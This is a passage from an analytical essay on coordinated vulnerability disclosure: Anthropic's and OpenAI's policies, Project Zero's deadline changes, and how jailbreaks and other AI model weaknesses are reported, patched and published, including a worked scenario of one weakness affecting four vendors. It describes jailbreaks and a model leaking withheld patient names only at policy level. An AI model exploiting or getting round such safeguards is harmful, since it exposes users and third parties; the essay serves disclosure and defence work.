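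The dashboard also shows a queue of findings that nobody outside Anthropic and its reviewers may know about. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers. The other 4,147 include some duplicates and known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The deadline for each flaw starts running only when a maintainer receives the report.

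The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the project has released a fix, even if users have not installed it. The figures therefore do not show how many machines remain vulnerable, which is the number that matters most to a hospital. They also cannot show whether an attacker found any of the flaws first.

In June, Schneier (2026) expressed suspicion in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. Almost none of the flaws had a patch, he thought something was odd about the data, and he objected to the lack of details. Anthropic has partly answered him with a ledger of hashes, which are strings of characters computed from documents. Even a small change to a document produces a different hash. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding first and the finding itself when its disclosure window closes, so anyone can check that the company did not rewrite it in between. This keeps the details from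 attackers until then, but the ledger can't prove that an unpublished flaw is real, and its dates come from Anthropic's own records.

### VulnCheck's complaints and Anthropic's answer

VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has a commercial interest in showing that other people's records are incomplete, but its criticisms are specific enough to check. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity compared two sentences in Anthropic's policy as it stood in June 2026. In one, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner. In the other, it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

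The two sentences are compatible if the first refers to a summary for defenders and the second to everything an attacker would want. A maintainer could easily read them differently, and the 2027 version keeps both sentences but changes the numbers. For a serious flaw patched on day 10, the first sentence suggests publication that day and the second suggests day 40.

Garrity's more damaging complaint was that ten findings had already passed the 90-day deadline without appearing on the ledger, and another 168 were due to pass it within a month. He also estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace so far. His follow-up, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), reported that Anthropic did not update the ledger from 22 May until it filled in the gaps about three months later. The 168 deadlines therefore appear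 to have passed without an update.

The backlog has grown since then. Between May and November, Anthropic added about 91 candidates and 21 reports a day to its count. The comparison is rough because the later count covers more models and leaves out duplicates.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Garrity directly, but it has added to the ledger one flaw whose omission he complained about, a FreeBSD operating system flaw it had publicised in April. In its November announcement, Anthropic also conceded that some serious flaws remained unpublished past the 90-day deadline. It gave their maintainers 30 more days.

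The extension may have spared some users an attack. But Project Zero's deadlines changed vendors' habits because vendors believed it would keep to them, and it made exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases. A maintainer who saw Anthropic let its 90-day deadlines pass has less reason to take a 30-day deadline seriously.

### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline. The company keeps its reports private by default and usually publishes only when the vendor or maintainer agrees. A security engineer reviews each report from an automated system before it goes out. This is a firmer commitment than Anthropic's, which is that a human will "generally" review such reports.

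OpenAI allows itself to publish without agreement when, for example, there is credible evidence of an attack, a maintainer cannot be reached or has not acted diligently, or OpenAI needs to protect itself, its users or the public. It may also tell a government response team instead of the public. OpenAI decides when any of these conditions applies.

This policy is the easiest of the three for a volunteer with 30 reports and a full-time job. But Google's researchers tried a similar approach for more than a decade before giving up on it, and a vendor that replies politely every month might leave a flaw unfixed for a long time. OpenAI expected to change its policy substantially as AI automated more of the work.

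### Early access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from general release, so that they could search their own software for flaws first. Quartz (2026) put the number of organisations at about 50 and described them as large companies and organisations that manage critical digital infrastructure.

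Participants initially had to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. An Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew said the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements. That is believable, since few banks would want a competitor to know how many flaws they had found in their own systems.

A confidentiality agreement that protects a bank from embarrassment can also stop it from warning others. In May 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning people about urgent risks. That month Anthropic loosened the terms for Project Glasswing partners, allowing them to share findings with security teams at other companies and with the public if they followed responsible disclosure practices.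 The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had been privately pressing for the same change.

Who gains from early access depends on whose software has the flaw. If a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a hole in its own browser, everyone who uses the browser benefits. This is the best argument for starting with large companies, whose products run on many machines.

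The case is much weaker for shared code. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in an open-source library that Harbour also uses. The partner can quickly repair its own copy. The original terms might have prevented it from telling the library's maintainer, which would have left the hospitals running Harbour exposed. Under the looser terms, the partner is allowed to tell the maintainer but isn't required to. If it ships its repaired copy to customers, attackers may learn of the flaw from that copy before the library's other users do.

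Project Zero, by contrast, by default declines requests from affected organisations to see reports under embargo, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who qualifies. Google's own product teams don't normally get early access either. This policy is fairer, but it would be hard to apply to a new AI model, because somebody has to use the model before anyone knows what flaws it can find.

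The head start is also less useful if outsiders can find the same flaws with other tools. Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at this work. If he is right, both attackers and the organisations left out already had the means to search for the flaws themselves.

By October the programme had found far more flaws than the public dashboard covers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thought it was too low. The total is about 25 times the number of flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source maintainers by November, and no public record shows how many of the 129,000 the partners have fixed.

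Anthropic then made Glasswing part of a wider programme with three levels of access. Open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first level. The level with the fewest restrictions is for a small group of organisations that Anthropic and the US government vet together. More defenders can now get access, but able newcomers with no record have the same difficulty as they would getting into an invitation-only conference.

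### The argument that 90 days is obsolete

Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, argued in 2026 that the 90-day disclosure window was obsolete and could not be reformed. He concluded that vendors should stop all other work to fix a critical flaw as soon as they receive a report of it.

He starts from the premise that whoever finds a flaw is no longer the only person who knows about it. In late April he reported a flaw that let shoppers mark an order as paid without paying. The company told him it had first heard of the flaw in March and he was the eleventh person to report it. He reasoned that if ten honest people had reported it before him in about six weeks, others had probably found it and kept quiet.

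This case is striking, but it may not be typical. Many bug hunters look for missing checks on online payments, and a shop that takes security reports attracts many such people. A subtle flaw in an operating system might go years before anyone else finds it. The payment flaw was also in a website, which the company could fix for all its customers at once, so a deadline designed for software that users have to update suits it badly.

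Next, Anand claimed that there is no longer a safe period after a patch is released. He read a public notice about fixes to React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, and built a working exploit in 30 minutes, with AI doing most of the work. The exploit could only stop a program from running, and he tested it on his own machine. Project Zero has since reached a similar view and now treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero.

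The premise is well supported, but it concerns what happens after a fix is released. In a 90+30 policy, it weakens the case for the 30-day wait after a fix more than the case for the 90 days allowed to produce one. It even strengthens the case for the Linux distributors' practice of keeping a flaw secret until they can all release the fix together.

His third premise is that embargoes no longer hold. He cited Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws whose embargo failed on the day it began, and an earlier Linux flaw called Copy Fail. An AI tool found Copy Fail in a search that took about an hour, after a researcher at the security firm Theori had an idea about which part of the system to search. The flaw had been in Linux for nine years, and attackers were using it within days of its publication on 29 April 2026.

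Copy Fail supports Anand's point about the speed of discovery and attack, but it is weak evidence against delaying disclosure. The attacks he described came after the details were public, although the kernel's developers already had a fix. A longer delay might have let more Linux distributors ship that fix first. The delay would have harmed users if attackers had already been using the flaw in secret, but Anand gives no evidence that they were.

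Even if all three premises are true, his conclusion is about vendors, and the 90-day rule is for finders. The rule sets the latest date for publication, and vendors can fix a flaw much sooner. A finder still has to decide what to do when the vendor hasn't fixed it, and to do that she needs some idea of how likely it is that someone else knows about the flaw.

### How likely is rediscovery?

Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate *r* per year. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a time *T* is

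1 − e^(−rT)

where *e* is about 2.718. A 10% chance over a full year corresponds to *r* = 0.105. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 2.6%. The right-hand column below assumes that AI makes the rate ten times as high. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements.

| Length of embargo | 10% chance per year | Ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.2% | 2.0% |
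| 30 days | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 45 days | 1.3% | 12.2% |
| 60 days | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| 90 days | 2.6% | 22.9% |

At the lower rate, there is a small risk that someone else will find the same flaw during a 90-day wait, and cutting the wait to 30 days hardly changes that risk. At the higher rate, someone else finds nearly one flaw in four before the 90-day deadline, and cutting the wait to 30 days removes almost two thirds of the risk.

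Two studies from 2017 estimated the rediscovery rate before AI tools. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders had found about 5.7% of a private stock of zero-days after a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly figure at 15% to 20% for a large set of flaws, mostly in browsers and phones. Using the formula, those estimates convert to between 1.4% and 5.4% over 90 days. They are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for flaws that AI finds.

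A single flaw can be rediscovered far more often than these rates suggest. Ten others found Anand's payment flaw in six weeks, a rate of about 87 a year, which gives a 21% chance of a new finder on any given day. Even a one-week embargo does little to keep a flaw like that secret, because someone else will probably find it within the week.

The formula leaves out several things. Discoveries probably come in bursts, for example when a company releases a better model and thousands of people use it to search the same programs in the same week. Some people who handle embargoed flaws worry that maintainers may paste the reports into public AI services, whose operators could train later models on them. A second finder may also be honest. If only one in five would misuse the flaw, the rate of dangerous rediscoveries is a fifth of the total, and the 22.9% in the table falls to about 5%.

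A shorter deadline reduces the risk only if it gets the flaw fixed sooner. Suppose a vendor will take 60 days to fix a flaw whatever the finder does. With a 90-day deadline, the higher rate gives a 16% chance that somebody else finds the flaw before the fix. With a 30-day deadline, the finder publishes an unfixed flaw on day 30 and attackers have a month to use it. The argument for 30 days therefore depends on whether maintainers can meet that deadline.

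### Thirty days and the people who write the fixes

Project Zero thinks that maintainers can learn to fix flaws faster. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team would drop its 90+30 policy and publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions remain for flaws under attack, flaws that others have already published, and vendors who ask for earlier publication. The team may still give hardware makers longer in rare cases.

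For a flaw in Harbour that Project Zero reported on day 0, the old and new rules give these publication dates:

| Harbour's fix comes out | 90+30 | 90 days flat | 30 days flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 30, unfixed |
| Day 100 | Day 120, with grace | Day 90, unfixed | Day 30, unfixed |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

Oddly, the first stage gives a quick vendor more time than before. If Harbour's maker releases a fix on day 20, the details now stay private until day 90 unless the maker asks otherwise. Under the old rule, they would have come out on day 50. Slower vendors get less time than before, and by 2028 nearly all vendors will.

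One reason for the change was the number of flaws. Silvanovich wrote that the team was finding several a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that it no longer had time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counted as fixed. A flat rule avoids that negotiation, and both sides can automate it.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure date. Silvanovich argued that it should not, because severity affects the harm a flaw can do but not the likelihood that an attacker will find it. But a finder deciding how long to wait presumably cares about the expected harm, which depends on both. Her stronger point is that her team reports only serious flaws, so it has less need to vary the date by severity.

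Before deciding, Project Zero consulted the vendors to whom it reports most often. Their main fear was that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also thought that a harsh deadline would push them to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others, and that a vendor that couldn't meet it might stop trying. The gradual timetable is a response to the concerns about exposing flaws and about vendors giving up. Vendors will still have a reason to fix Project Zero's reports first unless everyone who finds flaws sets similar deadlines.

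Rushing a patch is also risky. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, and its researchers often help to correct them. A maintainer with a 30-day deadline has less time to review and correct a patch.

Companies can at least hire more people, but volunteers maintain much of the software that companies rely on. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that these volunteers "are just going to burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that every flaw her team, Project Zero, had reported to a volunteer-run project in 2026 had a fix in less than 30 days, except one that took 31.

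The most likely explanation for the gap between that impressive record and Anthropic's 12% is the number and quality of the reports. Project Zero's researchers reproduce the flaws they report and help to fix them. Anthropic sent an average of about seven findings to each of 680 projects, most of them without an outside check, while other people with AI tools were writing to the same maintainers. A volunteer who can fix one well-documented flaw in a month may not be able to fix seven, or even work out which ones are real.

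Some of the companies that create this work have begun to share it. In June 2026, about 20 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a security response team that critical open-source projects can share, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic also offers maintainers free scanning and gives those who qualify six months of free access to its models. These offers will help well-known projects most. A small firm like Harbour's maker, which sells closed software to hospitals, is neither a critical open-source project nor a Glasswing partner, and would have the same 30 days as Microsoft.

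If the vendor misses the deadline, the hospitals can still restrict access to Harbour or switch it off. Google proposed a time limit in 2010 for this reason. Silvanovich now urges vendors to plan such measures for flaws they cannot patch in time. If staff at a hospital read the notice, they could block outside access to Harbour within an hour.

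## Disclosing flaws in AI models

Harbour's maker adds an assistant that answers questions about scanned documents, using a model rented from an AI developer. The researcher tests the new version and finds two problems. A missing check lets any user open another user's conversations with the assistant. The assistant also has instructions to hide patients' names from some staff, but it reveals the names about one time in five when a user words the request in a certain way.

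Harbour's programmers can add the missing check, so coordinated disclosure works as usual for that flaw. They cannot repair the model because another developer trained it, and that developer may reply that the model is behaving normally.

### Bugs in the product and weaknesses in the model

AI companies welcome reports of ordinary bugs much more readily than reports of weaknesses in their models. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, with data up to August 2025. They found no reporting channel at all for 36% of the vendors. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and those vendors disagreed about which ones they would accept:

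| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports of model extraction more consistently than reports of jailbreaks, and almost as consistently as reports of stolen data. Self-interest may explain part of the difference, since extraction threatens vendors' own property while jailbreaks mostly threaten other people. But extraction is also easier to judge, because it depends only on whether the attacker has a working copy of the model.

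Some vendors judge a reported flaw by its effect, regardless of how it was caused. One policy accepts manipulated output only if it changes a victim's account or data. This rule makes sense for protecting customers, who lose the same data whether the cause was a coding mistake or a manipulated model. It works less well for jailbreaks. One reason Google gave for rejecting them is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true of the user's account, but a jailbreak that helps the user with a weapon puts other people at risk, and they may never have used the product.

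### Where the software procedure stops working

Coordinated disclosure starts with a flaw that both the researcher and the developer can recognise. A test can show whether Harbour returns the wrong file, but a test of a model usually produces only a success rate. Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which could rule out a weakness that can be exploited only one time in five.

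People also disagree about what counts as an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses to be harder for a face-recognition system to identify. This is deliberate manipulation, but hardly anyone would call it hacking. Similarly, one company may forbid its model to give an answer that another company allows, so the same output can be a flaw in one product and a feature in the other.

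Random behaviour also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a weakness succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* attempts in a row all fail is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. A vendor that tries 300 times after a repair and never succeeds can therefore be fairly confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. At that rate, 100,000 attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 successes.

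The procedure also needs one maintainer responsible for the repair. One organisation may own the original model, another a version adapted by further training, and a third the product built on it. Harbour's maker could add a filter, but the AI developer would have to change the model, and the researcher may not know who that developer is. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies like Harbour's maker either forward such reports or tell researchers whose model their product uses.

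Models from different developers can have the same weakness without sharing any code. When a flaw is in a shared software library, the maintainer can fix it once and everyone who uses the library can take the fix. When four AI companies' models have the same weakness, each company may need to make its own repair, and warning one company doesn't help the other three unless somebody passes the warning on.

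Even a willing developer may be unable to patch a flaw. Retraining a model can be expensive, make it worse at ordinary work, or introduce new weaknesses. Musser and colleagues therefore expected companies to rely less on removing weaknesses than on mitigating them, which means making them harder to exploit or limiting the damage. Google has said that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible".

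Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, are more hopeful. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and they point out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two positions are compatible, since a company can block known jailbreaks quickly and still be unable to remove the tendency that makes new ones possible. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also add a filter for every user at once, whereas Harbour's maker has to wait for hospitals to install a fix.

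The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can release a better version but can't recall or change the copies that people already have. Old routers present a similar problem, but a router's owner usually wants it to be secure, while someone running an old copy of a model may have kept it because its safeguards are weak. Other users may have adapted their copies, so an attack or a repair may not work on every copy.

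Without a patch, it's hard to choose a safe publication date, because waiting may achieve little and publishing may leave people exposed indefinitely. The experts Musser and colleagues convened disagreed about which concern should count for more. One argued for greater secrecy because publishing an unfixable weakness makes its exploitation more likely. Another argued that secrecy is worthwhile mainly while someone is preparing a patch, so users should hear about an unfixable weakness early enough to protect themselves.

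The second argument is stronger when users can protect themselves. If Harbour's hospitals knew about the leaking names, they could switch the assistant off. The argument is weaker for a jailbreak that helps someone plan an attack on strangers, who can't protect themselves by changing a setting. A single deadline for all model weaknesses would therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

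### The 2022 workshop and its legal findings

Musser and colleagues reported on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford technology programme held in July 2022. The participants included lawyers, government officials responsible for AI, academics who study attacks on models, and industry staff who test AI systems by attacking them. The 17 authors included people from Microsoft, NVIDIA and DeepMind, and staff from OpenAI and Meta also attended the workshop.

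They recommended extending the existing procedures to AI rather than building separate ones. In their view, CVE numbers, severity scores and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many types of AI vulnerability, if security staff and machine-learning engineers adapted them together. They warned companies against handing the job to an existing security team without extra training and resources. They also wanted the field to learn from people who study bias in AI, who had long experience of models that fail because of their data or design.

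There was little evidence that existing procedures could handle flaws in AI models. As of September 2022, the authors knew of only one CVE entry for a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, and it concerned a spam filter. The workshop took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave hundreds of millions of people a model to experiment with. The advice to try existing procedures first was reasonable at the time, but it does not show that they work for jailbreaks.

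The workshop's findings on sharing information have held up better. Companies rarely told each other about attacks on their models, and participants from industry and government said that regular exchanges would help them. The workshop report recommended options ranging from informal meetings of the main companies to a formal organisation with its own records. A closed conference could serve as one of those meetings, provided that the companies with affected models attend. Many participants also wanted companies to disclose important trade-offs, such as giving up some security for performance, but emphasised that transparency should not mean telling the public about every vulnerability.

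The group advised against new legislation to punish attacks on AI. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely depends on whether someone gained access without authorisation, and a person who misleads a chatbot through her own account may not have done so. Another part of the law covers damage to data or programs, but it is unclear how broadly it applies. The group thought that malicious attacks were probably already illegal under other laws, and feared that a new offence of "AI hacking" would be too broad. It preferred to leave the question to the courts and asked US agencies to explain how their existing security powers apply to AI.

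They also considered the developers' liability. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, already acts against companies that fail to protect customers' data. They could imagine it doing the same to a company that deployed a vulnerable model, or that boasted of a model's robustness despite weaknesses it should have foreseen. However, the agency's authority over poor security was uncertain.

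Leaving the matter to the courts avoids a bad law, but researchers then can't be sure whether their work is legal. A company can reduce that uncertainty by promising not to sue them.

### Proposals for safe harbour and shared reports

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith within stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. To test whether a model will break its developer's rules, a researcher has to ask it to break them, and the company's systems may not distinguish her from a criminal. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

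If companies promised not to suspend researchers' accounts, criminals would claim to be researchers too. The proposed solution was to let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts deserve protection, or else to give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Universities would probably be good at vetting their own staff, but that would do little for independent researchers.

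Longpre et al. drew on their own and their colleagues' experience, so their evidence is informal. They described researchers who were unsure what they were allowed to publish and shared their findings with only a small group, such as close personal contacts. Some people also had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's access programmes. Closed venues could make both problems worse, since they give well-connected people another place to exchange findings.

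In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard flaw reports, broader safe harbour and a shared body to coordinate disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a body could work. It would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concerned them. Meta could receive every report about one of its Llama models, for example, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity. A researcher would then send one report without having to work out who needed it.

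The closest thing to that system so far is a free online reporting tool. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before building it. Even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report. The existing systems had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The group found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

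A FLARE-AI report has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The researcher chooses recipients from a list of dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. She can also download the report and send it herself. By default the tool stores nothing. CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped design it, and several contributors have committed to receiving reports through it.

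FLARE-AI reaches some recipients only by email, and a company that ignores emails from researchers can ignore these too. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

According to Piao and colleagues, 67% of AI vendors whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities offered some form of safe harbour in 2025, compared with 18% of vendors whose policies didn't mention them. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks. Several of the largest developers have also agreed to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders can't see how much they use the agreement.

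Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would rate each jailbreak, warn every affected company at the same time, set a limited embargo and pay the finder. A researcher who knows staff at only one company could then reach the others. But the clearinghouse would also hold many companies' unfixed weaknesses in one place, which would attract the sort of intruder who broke into vendor-sec, the private mailing list for Linux distributors. It could delete details once the companies had them, but it would need to keep some to check whether repairs worked.

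### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, allows researchers to look for conventional flaws in the company's websites and apps. It excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with their answers, though Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address. The company makes the same division in its bug bounty, a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws. The May 2026 terms describe the bounty as being for flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code.

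All three companies have more than one channel, and a researcher's freedom to tell others depends heavily on which one she uses:

| Channel | Does it take model weaknesses? | Telling other people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security reports | No | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Yes, for cyberattacks | After agreeing on timing |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Yes, from accepted researchers | Only with express consent, even after a fix |
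| OpenAI, security bounty | No | Has a route to publication |
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Yes, from accepted researchers | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| OpenAI, content form | Yes | Has no route to publication |
| Google, AI bounty | Some, but not harmful content | Has a route to publication |

The weapons bounties cover jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Carelessly publishing the prompts or the model's answers could help someone kill a lot of people, so there is good reason to keep those secret. But that doesn't require a researcher to permanently hide the fact that she found a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and warn governments and other affected companies at any time.

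Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme comes closer to those terms. It covers Claude Fable 5, which the US government reportedly suspended access to within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, though the programme does not pay for reports. Researchers may also tell other companies whose models have the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure on Anthropic rather than to the severity of the risk. The timing supports this explanation, but cyber jailbreaks may also be safer to discuss than instructions for a weapon.

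Google asks people to report harmful content through feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a report. A thumbs-down button is fine for reporting one offensive answer, but of little use for reporting a method that works across hundreds of questions.

Legal protection is also narrower than it looks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its policy in good faith, but it alone decides whether they have. The promise does not protect them from account suspension, as the technical half of the 2024 proposal would have. Because the policy excludes attacks on models, it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak has any protection. Under a 2022 US Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but the policy defines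 their work as testing security flaws, which may not include getting a model to produce hateful text.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it sets no deadline for fixing a flaw and no date after which a researcher may publish without its confirmation. Yet it gives other maintainers deadlines for the flaws it finds in their software. Having no deadline would be fair for jailbreaks, since a weakness in a model may have no fix, but this policy covers conventional bugs, which Anthropic's engineers can fix like anyone else's.

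### Taking an unfixed flaw to a closed venue

Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to "a third party or to the public" until the company has given written notice. Every guest at a conference is a third party, and the policy has no exception for private meetings. A researcher who has found an unfixed bug in an Anthropic product therefore can't present it at Offensive AI Con, even as a TLP:RED talk in the hotel library, unless the company agrees. Publishing the programme might also break the rule if the talk's title named the product.

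The rule is less clear for a jailbreak emailed to Anthropic, because the policy containing it excludes jailbreaks. Researchers in the cyber programme have to coordinate only the timing of public disclosure, though a careful researcher would also ask about private talks. Participants in the weapons bounties at Anthropic or OpenAI need the company's consent to speak, and at Anthropic they still need it after the flaw is fixed.

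A researcher who has signed no agreement and hasn't reported the flaw to the company is freer to talk about it. But the company's terms of service still apply to her account, and she can hardly expect safe harbour under a policy that she ignored. The company also can't start fixing the flaw unless one of its employees hears the talk.

The best course is for the researcher to ask the company for written permission to give a particular talk, stating the date, the kind of audience, the sharing rule and the amount of detail. Companies have a reason to agree when the guests include people who defend similar models, but those guests often work for competitors, which is a reason to refuse. At Offensive AI Con, the researcher would also have to mark the talk RED to rule out a recording.

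### One weakness, four vendors

Suppose the researcher now finds a weakness that makes models reveal information they should withhold. It affects models from four invented companies: Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm. Cedar publishes its weights, and the others run their models on their own servers. She makes 200 attempts on each model, which is enough to estimate a success rate but, she hopes, too few to get her accounts closed.

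She must next decide where to report the flaw. Birch's bounty pays well but requires a non-disclosure agreement. Signing it first might prevent her from warning the other three companies, so she starts with channels that require no signature and writes to all four on the same day. She gives each company the results for its own model and mentions that others are affected, without naming them. She can't fully hide which ones, because anyone at Birch who reads her method could try it on Ash.

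She proposes that everyone keep quiet for 60 days. The results by the end of that period are:

| Company | Success rate at first | Success rate on day 60 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 62% | 2% | Added a filter on day 12 |
| Birch | 35% | 35% | Asked for 30 more days |
| Cedar | 48% | 5% in the new version, 48% in old copies | Released a new version on day 40 |
| Elm | 41% | 41% | Sent an automatic reply |

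Companies do sometimes stay silent, as Elm has. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that a jailbreak had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response. With Elm, the researcher tries a second address in the first week and a friend of a friend in the second. In the third week she brings in CERT/CC, which can't force Elm to answer but may have better contacts and may get more attention than she does.

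On day 30 she receives an invitation to a closed conference whose speakers include an engineer from Elm. A talk might reach him, but it would also reach a hundred other people while three of the four models were unprotected. Ash's terms, which resemble Anthropic's, forbid such a talk without written consent. She accepts the invitation, gives no talk, and asks the engineer over coffee who at Elm reads security reports. This is a good use of a closed conference, but it depends on getting an invitation.

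By day 60 Elm has still not replied. If she waits until all four companies have finished, the slowest one determines when she publishes. Even if each company independently had an 80% chance of finishing within 60 days, the chance that all four would is only about 41% (0.8⁴). If she publishes the method now, Elm will probably act quickly, but attackers will have the method before Elm has a fix. They could immediately use it on Birch's model and the old copies of Cedar's, and they might find a variation that gets past Ash's filter.

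She could instead publish a warning that leaves out the method but names the affected products, describes the kind of harm and gives the success rates. A hospital using Elm's model could then add its own filter or change supplier. The warning might also help a skilled attacker by revealing that a weakness exists. If the weakness were easy to rediscover, that could be a serious risk, and she would have reason to leave out the success rates and describe the harm more vaguely.

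She offers Birch its 30 days and asks all three companies that answered to approve the text. Birch and Cedar agree. Ash's lawyers want her to leave out its name, and she has little to bargain with because she tested its model under terms with no deadline. On day 61 she publishes a warning about Birch, Cedar and Elm. Ash repaired its model fastest, but its customers don't learn that anything was wrong.

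She still has to decide about the method. She could present the details to people who build defences for models once Birch has a filter and Elm has either added one or faced public pressure for a few more weeks. The old copies of Cedar's model will remain vulnerable however long she waits, so she can't make fixing them a condition of speaking.

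## Whether attack research should be published

The researcher who found one weakness in four companies' models has published a warning, but not her method. If she publishes the method, attackers can use it straight away, and defenders can study it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide which group gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe also warned AI researchers not to assume that publishing an attack helps defenders just because it often does in software security.

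They wrote mainly about AI that people could misuse, such as programs that generate fake news, and less about hacking. They considered only whether publication increases or reduces deliberate harm. They left its other benefits, such as advancing science and letting outsiders see what AI companies are working on, for a separate judgement. A result that does badly on their test might therefore still deserve publication.

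### What decides who gains

Publication gives an attacker nothing new if she would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. She might make the discovery herself, hear of it from another attacker, or read it in another researcher's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should disregard the last possibility. If 20 teams make the same discovery and each publishes because it is sure another will, the discovery comes out even if all 20 would have preferred to keep it quiet. They suggest that a researcher ask instead which decision she would want the whole field to follow. This is a sensible way to set publication norms, but it is less helpful to someone who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week, because her silence can't stop it.

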